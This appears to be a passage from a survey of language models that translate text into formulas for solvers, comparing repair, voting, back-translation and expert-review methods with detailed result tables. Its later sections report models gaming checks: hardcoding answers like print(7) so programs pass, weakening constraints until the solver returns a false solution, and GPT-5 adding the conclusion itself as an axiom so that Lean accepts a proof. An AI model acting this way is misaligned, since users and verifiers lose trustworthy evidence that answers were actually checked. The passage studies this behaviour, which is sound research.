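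Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, start from the fact that people's background beliefs differ. If a birthday invitation doesn't mention gifts, for example, reasonable people can hold beliefs that lead to different answers about whether a guest should bring one. The paper therefore counts a conclusion as true if most people's beliefs, added to the premises, would prove it. Its system, PACS, uses a language model to propose several sets of beliefs, expands each set until it yields an answer, and takes a majority vote.

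With Llama 3.3 70B, PACS scored 88% on a version of FOLIO with some links between words removed, compared with 77% for a vote over 20 chains of thought. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, the scores were 91% and 90%. All the beliefs come from one model, so the vote reflects that model's predictions of what people believe. Each question also has a single reference answer, so these scores don't measure how well PACS predicts a real split of opinion.

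### Letting the model add background facts

Models sometimes add background facts without being told to. Ye and colleagues noticed that SatLM's model counted chickens and cows together when a question asked about "animals", and applied a rule about primary colors to something red. This is convenient, but the added fact becomes part of the translation, where a reader can't easily separate it from what the text states.

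Lalwani and colleagues made the step explicit in NL2FOL, a system for detecting logical fallacies. A language model splits an argument into a claim and what supposedly follows from it, and lists the properties each part mentions. The system then checks each pair of properties and adds a rule whenever one implies the other, such as that jumping on a skateboard implies doing a skateboarding trick. An SMT solver tests whether the resulting argument is valid, and if it isn't, the system reports a fallacy.

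Each test combined fallacies from quiz websites or climate news with an equal number of valid arguments. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall, and all figures are approximate percentages.

| Test set | Measure | Without background facts | With background facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz websites | accuracy | 54 | 78 |
| | valid arguments called fallacies | 81 | 26 |
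| | fallacies accepted as valid | 12 | 18 |
| Climate news | accuracy | 57 | 80 |
| | valid arguments called fallacies | 80 | 20 |
| | fallacies accepted as valid | 6 | 20 |

Without background facts, the system rejected almost everything, including four out of five valid arguments. Adding background facts fixed most of these errors, but the system then accepted more fallacies as valid, over three times as many for climate news.

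In a review of 100 wrong predictions, 54 came from the step that adds background facts. This step missed the rule linking fields to being outside. It also couldn't supply the rule that anyone sitting on a park bench is in a park, because the system compares only one property with one other, and this rule combines two (sitting on something, and that thing being a park bench).

Some of the facts the model added were false. To show that a woman standing at a podium is at the podium, it added a formula meaning that if anyone stands at something, everyone is at it. The final verdict, "valid", was still correct and counted as a success, so accuracy overstates the quality of the added facts.

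*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGOS, a system that adds facts only when the problem remains unsolved. A SAT solver lists what already follows from the premises. A language model then uses one or two of these results to propose a further rule, which the system keeps if the same model rates it as common sense and relevant. This repeats until the solver reaches an answer or enough of the model's chains of thought agree on one.

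The researchers tested ARGOS on problems with some background facts removed. On the family stories of CLUTRR, ARGOS with Llama 3 70B scored 78%, compared with 69% for a vote over 20 chains of thought. It corrected 112 of the vote's wrong answers and changed 35 correct ones to wrong ones. The researchers checked the added rules against the known family relations and found that none changed a problem's correct answer, so the 35 errors probably came from the chains of thought that ARGOS also uses. Family relations are a favorable case because people rarely disagree about how to define them.

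When the facts are less certain, a model can often find some to support either side. Feng and Hunter prompt DeepSeek-V3.2 to write one chain of statements that leads from a premise to a claim, and another that leads from the same premise to a neutral or contradictory conclusion. A model that already favors an answer can likewise add statements that support it, or in the extreme case add the answer itself as a premise. The solver's proof then depends on assumptions that the text's author never stated and might reject.

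### Keeping to the text

The alternative is to formalize only what the text states and accept more "uncertain" answers. LINC mostly does this. Olausson and colleagues reported that its "true" and "false" answers were more reliable than those of chain of thought, but that it found fewer of them.

Accuracy can suffer much more when the text depends heavily on background knowledge. In the ARGOS tests, SatLM's method scored 50% on the true-or-false versions of CLUTRR and PrOntoQA, no better than guessing, even though the researchers had filtered out faulty translations. These tests exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose or altered the questions so that the stated premises would not settle them. In the contract study, which used real clauses and strict labels, Z3 still answered "neutral" for many hypotheses that the passages do entail. Some of these "neutral" answers therefore arise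 because the formulas lose part of the text, not because a background fact is missing.

*Know Your Limits* proposes combining the two approaches. The system would start from the strict result and, when it is "neutral", use the solver to find the smallest set of extra statements that would make the hypothesis entailed or contradicted. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept those statements, without having to list all the relevant background knowledge in advance. The researchers haven't tested this, and the system would need to restrict which statements count, because the smallest addition that proves a hypothesis is often the hypothesis itself.

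## Detecting and repairing a wrong translation

A deployed system has no correct formula to compare its translation with, so it must rely on indirect signs of error. Each sign reveals only some semantic failures.

| Signal | Semantic failures it can expose | Semantic failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | none | all |
| Contradiction or ambiguity | constraints that clash or leave several answers | errors that still leave exactly one answer |
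| Disagreement between samples | errors that vary from sample to sample | errors that most samples share |
| Translation back into English | formulas that change meaning on the way back | errors that survive the round trip |
| Human review | whatever the reviewer notices | whatever the reviewer overlooks |

### Error messages

An error message shows only that a formalization doesn't run, which is why Logic-LM's repair step raised the execution rate but hardly changed accuracy on the problems that did execute. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of extra repair rounds on AR-LSAT's law school admission puzzles, with GPT-4o writing one program per question.

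| Repair rounds allowed | Execution rate (%) | Accuracy when executed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8 | 41.1 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 96.5 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 97.4 | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 37.3 | 36.5 |

They conclude that more repair can make programs run without making them right. That may be true, but repair can't have caused the drop in the last row. After two rounds only 6 of the 230 programs still failed, so a third round could change at most 6 answers, all of which already counted as wrong. The 21-question drop in accuracy must come from variation between runs.

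Error messages are also becoming rarer on some tasks. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tried repair from error messages alone with four recent models. It added 10.7 points on constraint problems in MiniZinc, where many programs didn't run, but nothing on logic and planning problems, because nearly all the wrong formalizations there ran without errors.

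### Contradictions

When a solver finds the constraints unsatisfiable, either the translation is wrong or the problem has no solution, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. The system in *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) also gives the model a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold but would be satisfiable if any one of them were removed.

Suppose a model translates a puzzle about four seats into three constraints: Ann sits in seat 4, Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy sits next to Dee. The solver finds a contradiction, so the system removes each constraint in turn and runs the solver again. Removing the constraint on Cy and Dee leaves the contradiction in place, so the system discards it. Removing either constraint on Ann makes the rest satisfiable, so the system puts both back. These two constraints form the core, which narrows the search for the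 error but doesn't identify which of the two is wrong.

Sarkar tested this on 77 problems such as scheduling and map coloring, 14 of which had no solution. When DeepSeek-V3.2 learned only that the solver had found no answer, it produced false solutions to 11 of the 14, compared with 1 when it was given the core. In one of the 11, the task was to color four points, all connected to each other, using three colors and giving connected points different colors. The model weakened the rule about connected points until the solver returned a coloring.

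Sarkar credits the core for this difference, but the prompt with the core also told the model to leave the constraints alone if the problem really had no solution, and the bare message did not. That instruction could explain much of the improvement. With Gemma 4 31B, neither kind of feedback led to false solutions, and their overall results differed by one problem.

A contradiction can only reveal constraints that are too strong, not ones that the model left out.

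### Draft-and-Prune

Ambiguity is a sign of the opposite error, constraints that are too weak. SatLM used both signs to abstain. Draft-and-Prune, which Ni and colleagues published in March 2026, uses them to choose among many attempts at a multiple-choice question:

1. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language. It lists the people and things in the puzzle, the values each variable can take, and the constraint that each sentence should become. This step is random, so the plans differ.
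2. The model writes a program for each plan, this time with no randomness, to keep syntax errors down.
3. If a program fails, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to twice.
4. The solver tests each answer option and returns the ones that fit the question.
5. The system discards the program if no option fits or if several do.
6. The remaining programs vote. If none remain, the question counts as wrong.

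For example, Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee sit in a row of four seats. Ann does not sit next to Bob, and Cy is in seat 2. Which of these must be true?

- (A) Ann is in seat 1.
- (B) Bob sits next to Cy.
- (C) Dee is not in seat 1.
- (D) Dee is not in seat 4.

If Dee were in seat 1, Ann and Bob would have to take seats 3 and 4, side by side, so the answer is C.

| Translation | Options that must be true | Result |
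|---|---|---|
| Correct | C | kept, right |
| Rule about Cy omitted | none | discarded |
| Extra rule that Dee is in seat 3 | C and D | discarded |
| Seats counted from the wrong end, so Cy is in seat 3 | D | kept, wrong |

The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT in percent. A path is one plan with its program.

| | One path | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 41.8 | 45.13 |
| With pruning | 36.4 | 78.43 |

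Pruning is useful only with many samples. With one sampled program per question, it left an answer for only 43.3% of the questions, but 84.1% of those answers were right. With 20, at least one program survived pruning for 91.7% of the questions, and accuracy on those was about the same, at 85.5%. Without pruning, extra samples hardly helped, because the faulty programs were still counted in the vote.

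The plans also have to differ from one another. When Ni and colleagues removed the randomness from the drafting step, GPT-4o's accuracy with 20 paths fell from 78.0% to 60.2%, while its accuracy with a single path stayed at about 39%.

They then examined 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong. For 19, the system had discarded every program. For 16, none of the surviving programs gave the right answer, and for the other 16, a wrong answer outvoted the right one. The method also used about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o, compared with about 40,000 for twenty chains of thought, though the majority vote of those chains was right only 38.4% of the time. Some newer models solve nearly all of these puzzles by chain of thought, which leaves less room for improvement.

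### When exactly one option is right

Draft-and-Prune assumes that exactly one option is correct. A law school exam guarantees this, so a translation that makes no option or several options correct must contain an error. Most real questions come without that guarantee. If someone asks which of five time slots would suit a meeting, the answer may be none or three.

Without the guarantee, the filter can select a wrong translation. Suppose option C in the seating puzzle were "Dee is in seat 1". None of the four options would then have to be true, so the system would discard the correct translation and keep the one that counts the seats from the wrong end, which supports D.

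Pruning made practically no difference on the three other benchmarks that Ni and colleagues used. On ProofWriter, for instance, accuracy was 98.33% with and without it. They point out that accuracy there was already close to the maximum. Another reason is that ProofWriter's answers are true, false and unknown. Premises that don't contradict each other always give exactly one of these labels, so the filter can catch only contradictions. The 33-point gain on AR-LSAT is therefore poor evidence about questions that come without a guarantee.

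### Fixed checks instead of self-review

A model can also review its own formalization, but it may misread the text the same way twice or find faults that aren't there. DRAGO, a system by Vaccarino and colleagues, replaces this review with checks that ordinary programs run. It works with SMT-LIB for logic, MiniZinc for constraint problems and PDDL for planning.

Some checks examine only the formalization, for example to confirm that it uses the given predicates with the right number of arguments. Others run the solver to see whether the premises contradict each other or neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A third group compares the formalization with the text by fixed rules, and would report a mismatch if a planning problem mentions five blocks and the PDDL file declares four.

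The language model receives the findings and proposes a rewrite. DRAGO keeps the rewrite only if it runs and the checks find fewer or less serious problems than before. In logic, if a rewrite changes the answer from "uncertain" to "true", DRAGO also requires a second formalization, written from scratch, to give "true".

The table shows accuracy in percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both repair methods had one round.

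| Benchmark | One attempt | Self-review | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 75.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| ProverQA, hard problems (logic) | 77.1 | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| Text2Zinc (constraints) | 17.5 | 29.6 | 42.2 |
| CP-Bench (constraints) | 35.6 | 55.9 | 62.9 |
| Planetarium (planning) | 58.0 | 58.7 | 60.7 |

Averaged across all four models and five benchmarks, DRAGO scored 12.9 points higher than a single attempt and 8.7 points higher than self-review. On Planetarium, faults in the benchmark's problem texts limited every method to 80.7%.

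Self-review turned 11.8% of the correct formalizations into wrong ones, more than it repaired. DRAGO did this to 1.3%, and its rule for accepting rewrites explains part of the difference. In the logic tests, the checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong formalizations but also 42.6% of the correct ones. Many of these false alarms probably come from treating an open conclusion as a fault, since "uncertain" is the correct label for about a third of the problems. The acceptance rule then rejected 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have spoiled a correct answer.

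DRAGO also beat Draft-and-Prune in three of four comparisons on logic problems. This is weak evidence about Draft-and-Prune as a whole, because it ran with only one path, so it could not use voting, and these problems gave it little to prune. The main blind spot that Vaccarino and colleagues report is an omitted constraint or goal, because the formalization still runs and may contain nothing the checks can detect.

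### Comparing samples: CLOVER

LINC takes a majority vote over the answers from several translations. CLOVER, the system presented in *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024), compares the formulas themselves, one sentence at a time. It also changes how the model writes each formula.

In one AR-LSAT puzzle, the Sales division has tours on two days in a row "and on no other days." With Logic-LM's prompt, GPT-4o translated the first half of this sentence correctly but turned the second half into a formula that is always true. CLOVER has the model find the simplest statement in the sentence and then add the other parts one by one, translating each longer version with the help of the earlier ones. Here the sequence might start with Sales having a tour, add the two consecutive days, and finally add "and on no other days":

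```
∃d (toured(d) = Sales ∧ toured(d+1) = Sales
    ∧ ∀e (toured(e) = Sales → e = d ∨ e = d+1))
```

A sentence can often be divided in more than one way, so CLOVER collects several formulas for it. In the simpler version of the check, a solver groups equivalent formulas, and the system picks one from the largest group. Like any majority vote, this fails if most of the formulas share a mistake.

The second version uses counterexamples. Suppose one candidate is the formula above and another lacks its second line. The solver looks for a case in which they disagree, such as a week with tours of Sales on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. The shorter formula is true of that week and the longer one is false. The language model then judges whether the original sentence is true of that week. If it correctly answers no, the system drops the shorter formula and compares the longer one with the next candidate.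 Judging one week is probably easier for the model than judging a formula, but the result still depends on how the model reads the sentence. If every candidate contains the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

With GPT-4o and a chain-of-thought fallback, CLOVER scored 62.8% on AR-LSAT, compared with 42.4% for Logic-LM, and 75.4% on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, compared with 45.4%. Its gains over Logic-LM were smaller on FOLIO (3.4 points) and ProofWriter (1.4 points). The next table breaks down the results by part of the method.

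| Translation | Choice among formulas | AR-LSAT (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | none | 53.3 | 45.4 |
| Whole sentence, five samples | largest group | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| Piece by piece | none | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Piece by piece | largest group | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| Piece by piece | counterexamples | 62.8 | 75.4 |

On AR-LSAT, the first row is already 11 points above Logic-LM, without either of CLOVER's main ideas. The gain presumably comes from the preparation step, in which the model declares all names and functions and lists the sentences before translating any of them. On ZebraLogic, most of the gain came from the piece-by-piece translation. Counterexamples improved on grouping by only about one point on each benchmark.

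Ryu and colleagues traced 78.6% of CLOVER's remaining errors on a hand-checked part of AR-LSAT to the preparation step and to causes such as the limits of Z3's language. Comparing candidate formulas can't reveal a faulty declaration, because they all share it.

Comparing samples also works only when they differ, and samples from newer models often don't. When Vaccarino and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of 500 hard ProverQA problems three times, the three versions differed on only 7 problems. In their logic tests with two Claude models, picking a correct sample whenever one existed would have raised accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.3%, while DRAGO reached 88.8%.

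### Translating the formula back

Another test is to translate the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third step, in which the model translates that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model decides which of the three steps went wrong, and the system redoes that step and the ones after it, up to three times.

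They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. The table gives the percentage of rules for which the two formulas agreed.

| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 |

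GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step in 83% of traffic cases and 97% of wildlife cases. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second formula is translated from the first and not from the rule. Suppose the rule is that every researcher who attended got a badge, and the first formula omits the condition about researchers. The model correctly translates this formula as "Everyone who attended got a badge" and correctly translates that back, so the two formulas agree and both are wrong. If the second and third steps are perfect, the test passes even if the first step was wrong. The test can reveal mistakes in the first step only indirectly, because a rule that is hard to translate once is likely to be hard to translate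 again. Repairs to the later steps also raise agreement without changing the formula the system will use.

Amrollahi and colleagues therefore also compared each rule with its English back-translation, using a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model labeled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the test and 29% of those that failed. Passing is a useful sign of a correct translation, but the small model is unreliable on legal text.

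In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini to translate 2,100 short English specifications into Boolean formulas and back. The system accepts a formula if the original and the back-translation share enough words, with rare words counting more. Word overlap can't replace a comparison of meaning, because "Ann does not sit next to Bob" and "Ann does sit next to Bob" differ by one word, while a good paraphrase may share few words with the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't test whether the formula matches the text.

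Without the filter, the solver's verdict (satisfiable or not) was right for 94.46% of the specifications. Requiring a score of at least 75 out of 100 kept 67.7% of them, and the verdict was right for 94.2% of those, so rejecting the rest did not improve accuracy. The score looks more useful by another measure in the paper.

| Similarity score | Specifications | Equivalence rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
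| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3 |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6 |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2 |
| below 70 | 552 | 54.1 |

This puts overall equivalence at about 84%, ten points below verdict accuracy. Some gap is normal, because a wrong formula can easily be satisfiable when the correct one is. But the figures are slightly inconsistent. According to the table, at least 94.7% of the accepted formulas were equivalent to the reference. Equivalent formulas always give the right verdict, so at least 94.7% of the verdicts should have been right, but only 94.2% were.

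Other systems use back-translation as one check among several. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which concerns mathematical theorems in the proof language Lean, hides code comments from the model that translates back, because comments often repeat the original sentence and the model could copy them instead of translating the formula. The system also checks each theorem numerically and tests whether it is trivially true. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a translation can be wrong even when its back-translation matches the original, and instead checks clause by clause, in both directions, that nothing is missing or added. This check can catch the lost condition about researchers, provided the model that compares the clauses detects it.

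### Expert review: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A person can in principle find any error by comparing a formula with its source, but reviewing every translation is too slow for most uses. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks formalize a policy document once and reuse the result, which spreads the work of review over many uses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the service, which companies can use to check a chatbot's answers against their own rules.

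A language model reads the document section by section and writes variables and rules for an SMT solver, which the system merges into one policy model. Experts can then read the rules in a fixed English form, ask for corrections and run test questions. The system also checks for unused variables and contradictory rules.

When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy model's variables. By default, all three translations must agree. The solver then labels the answer "valid" if it follows from the policy and the premises, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it does neither. Other labels cover ambiguous translations and premises that contradict the policy.

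In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season, gives seniors 40% off and adds a $10 fee and 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and it says no. The ordinary price is $35.75, so the answer looks right. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar, which lowers the senior discount to 25%, and with $15 of credit the total is about $35.34. The solver finds this case, so the label is "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

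### What 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%, which they define as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

One evaluation tested 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 checks, using policy models that no expert had reviewed. The answer was correct in 1,131 checks and wrong in 558. The system approved the answer in 179 checks, including 10 where it was wrong. Soundness, the share of all checks that did not approve a wrong answer, was therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

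The 99.4% figure is the share of all requests that did not end in a wrong approval. An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in one. Among approved answers, 169 of 179 (94.4%) were right. The 99.4% means little without the number of approvals, because a system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this data. An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approved, which was 14.9%.

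| Method | Soundness (%) | Approved answers that were right (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 99.2 | 93.2 | 16.9 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Three language models judge the text, all agree | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
| LINC | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 |

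Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut total approvals from 344 to 179. At the old error rate, 179 approvals would have included 14 wrong ones. So most of the drop in wrong approvals came from approving fewer answers, and only a small part came from a lower error rate.

When an answer isn't approved, the system can return the solver's findings to the chatbot for revision or pass the question to a person. With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same system judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct. On the test set, whose policies no expert had reviewed, ten rounds raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

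An and colleagues used 62 test cases to measure the effect of expert review on an airline's refund policy. Recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. About two-thirds of the cases had been used in the review, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

The review took several hours and turned up problems that no automatic check could settle. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. In another case, the reviewers found an error because two rules contradicted each other. One denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding by the airline. The translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first.

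Documents with tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions remain hard to formalize without such a review. The experts review only the policy, and the system still translates each new answer automatically. Even with the reviewed airline policy, the system did not approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

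## Models that solve the problem themselves or invent premises

A solver can return the right answer without solving the problem. For the fish problem, a model could work out in its own reasoning that Bob caught 7 fish and then write the one-line program `print(7)`. The program runs and its output is correct, so it counts as a success in both execution rate and accuracy when executed, just as a faithful set of equations would. In a deduction problem, the model could add the conclusion to the premises, and the prover would prove it in one step.

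Neither formalization gives the user the benefit of a solver. A person can check a set of constraints against the problem text, but `print(7)` contains no constraints to check. If the model had miscalculated and written `print(10)`, Python would have printed 10, so the answer is only as reliable as the model's chain of thought. The solver's log also looks normal because the answer comes from a real run, unlike the contract labels that models falsely presented as Z3's output.

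### Solving before writing the program

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines the trace that a reasoning model writes before its program. It looks for text that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns, which is the solver's job. It does not count restating the rules, planning the code or deciding what an ambiguous rule means.

The researchers took 100 problems from each of four datasets. The tasks were fitting a meeting into several people's calendars, planning a day of meetings across a city, solving ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, and restacking blocks (BlocksWorld). Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote two programs per problem, one in Python and one in a declarative language, which was PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote only one per problem, because the model behind its interface changed during the study.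 Together, the three models produced 2,000 outputs. In the Python and Z3 prompts, the researchers told the models to write a program instead of solving the problem in prose. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, labeled every paragraph of the traces and agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 test paragraphs.

In one problem, Emily, Melissa and Frank need a half-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, and Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30. Before writing any code, GPT-OSS noted from the calendars that Emily is free until 10:00 and Melissa until 9:30, and concluded that the meeting must start at 9:00. It then wrote a correct program that loops over the possible starting times and finds 9:00 again. The duplicated work made up 28% of the trace.

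The models did some of the solving themselves in 85% of the traces and reached a complete answer in 77%. This solving used 24% of all reasoning tokens.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per trace | Tokens spent on solving | Complete answers in the trace that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26,572 | 6,123 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15,310 | 3,788 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,892 | 575 | 13 |

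The amount of solving in the traces also grows with problem size, and a solver is supposed to prevent this growth. It rose from 3,873 tokens per trace on the smallest third of the city-meeting problems to 10,971 on the largest third.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had noticed the behavior when they labeled 160 traces by hand for *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about the code. They suspected that models do this because their training rewards reaching a solution, and that it lowers accuracy. The 2026 study found no such loss. Among outputs for the same problem, a 10-percentage-point increase in solving was associated with a 0.7-point increase in accuracy (confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2). Programs crashed more often when the trace contained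 no solving (25% against 12%), so working through the problem may even help a model write code that runs.

### What the program takes from the trace

Most programs recomputed the answer, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took something from the trace. A small puzzle from the paper shows the ways a program can do this. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Two arrangements fit. Suppose the model settles on Ann, Bob, Cy in its trace.

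| Kind of program | What it might do here | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | print "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | state both rules and add `bob == 2` | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | search under both rules, but try Ann, Bob, Cy first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | state both rules and search | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

When the answer in the model's trace was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs passed. This follows almost from the definition, since a hardcoded program prints whatever the model concluded in its trace. The more informative result is that 27 of the 84 programs that searched (32%) still passed, which estimates the chance of recovery lost by hardcoding. When the answer in the trace was right, all 26 hardcoded programs passed, so a test of the output alone can't tell them from programs that searched.

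Programs that compute the answer independently can also be wrong. Of the 84, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, although they had computed it themselves. The model had probably misread a rule and written the same mistake into the program.

Hardcoding was rare except when GPT-OSS wrote Python for the city-meeting problems, which accounted for 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs. In one trace, the model worked out that the traveler should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, reach the Presidio at 11:15 and meet Robert until 1:15. Its program only prints sentences stating this plan. The plan was correct and the program passed, but the program has no rule about when Robert is available or how long the meeting must last, so nobody can check it against the problem.

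### Python compared with Z3 and PDDL

Qwen and GPT-OSS did more of the solving themselves when they had to write Python than when they had to write the declarative language. The table shows the increase in the share of the trace spent on solving, in percentage points, for the same problems.

| Dataset | Declarative language | Extra solving with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars | Z3 | 6 |
| City meetings | Z3 | 20 |
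| Grid puzzles | Z3 | 3 |
| BlocksWorld | PDDL | 16 |

In the city-meeting problems, a Z3 program can leave the order of the meetings to the solver, but a Python program has to search through the possible orders. A model writing that search can easily start carrying it out itself. The gap is small for calendars, where the search is trivial, and for grid puzzles, where a short Python program can try every permutation. The BlocksWorld figure is less certain, because the PDDL prompt also supplied a file with the starting and goal positions.

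Of the 100 Z3 programs Qwen wrote for the city meetings, 71 produced no output. The failing programs typically called methods that don't exist.

### Hiding the values until run time

Researchers tried two warnings telling models not to solve the problems themselves, and each reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. With the first warning, GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs for the city-meeting problems fell from 40 to none, but its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15. With the second, hardcoded programs fell to one and partly fixed programs to 7. The partly fixed programs persisted because the model still chose the order of the meetings in its trace and wrote that order into the code.

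Withholding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, such as Person1, T3 or D1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In this form, the fish problem would read "Ann, Bob and Cy caught N1 fish in total. Ann caught N2 more than Bob, and Cy caught N3 times as many as Ann." A model can write the three equations from this, but it can't solve the problem itself and write a program that only prints the answer, such as `print(7)`.

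With placeholders, the models spent 97% fewer tokens solving the problems themselves, down from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to +5.9). GPT-OSS had the largest gain, on city meetings in Python, where its accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. Of the 28 problems it newly solved there, its earlier program had taken something from the trace in 13.

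The method works only if a problem's values separate cleanly from its structure, and it was tested only on the calendar and city-meeting problems. It hides the numbers from the model but not the algebra. In the fish problem, a model could still rearrange the equations itself and write `bob = (N1 - N2 * (1 + N3)) / (2 + N3)`, so it would still be doing the planning. A declarative language protects against this better. Qwen's traces also grew by 54%, partly because the model had to allow for values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00.

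Giving the models five problems in one prompt cut solving by 62%, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

### Added axioms in Lean

In logic problems, a model can get a proof accepted by adding premises that the problem doesn't state. Kim and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The models wrote each problem's premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and its conclusion as a theorem, whose proof Lean checks. An accepted proof shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, including any that the model invented.

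The test used 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of deduction. Each model attempted every problem three times in each set-up.

In the simplest set-up, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass, and could answer "uncertain" if it found no proof. Kim and colleagues then pressured the model by telling it which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem. In one variant, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. A faithful translation of consistent premises can't support both answers, so two successful proofs mean that the translation changed.

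The models showed little sign of forcing proofs and mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty FOLIO problems, no combination of model and prompt produced proofs in both directions for more than 4 of the remaining problems. On Multi-LogiEval, the maximum was 11, although ambiguous questions explain some of these cases.

A language model acting as judge also examined 124 wrong "true" or "false" answers from the one-pass runs and rated the formalization faithful in 95. A valid proof from a faithful formalization can't give a wrong answer to a sound question, so these 95 cases must come from faulty questions or from errors the judge missed. The judge did miss some errors, including one in the problem about Max's designs, where DeepSeek-R1 explicitly assumed in its trace that they were designs Max adores.

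Kim and colleagues then separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. In a second call, it received this file and the original text, and had to replace `sorry` with a proof without changing anything else. Wrong "true" and "false" answers on FOLIO rose from 21 to 111 for GPT-5 and from 20 to 72 for DeepSeek-R1, out of 609 attempts each.

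GPT-5 added axioms during the proof step in 107 of 909 attempts across both datasets, while DeepSeek-R1 added or altered axioms in only 2. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of GPT-5's cases.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the text or common sense | 13 |
| An axiom that makes the axioms contradict each other | 12 |
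| Other | 4 |

GPT-5 appears to add axioms as a last resort. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in only some runs. Runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without them.

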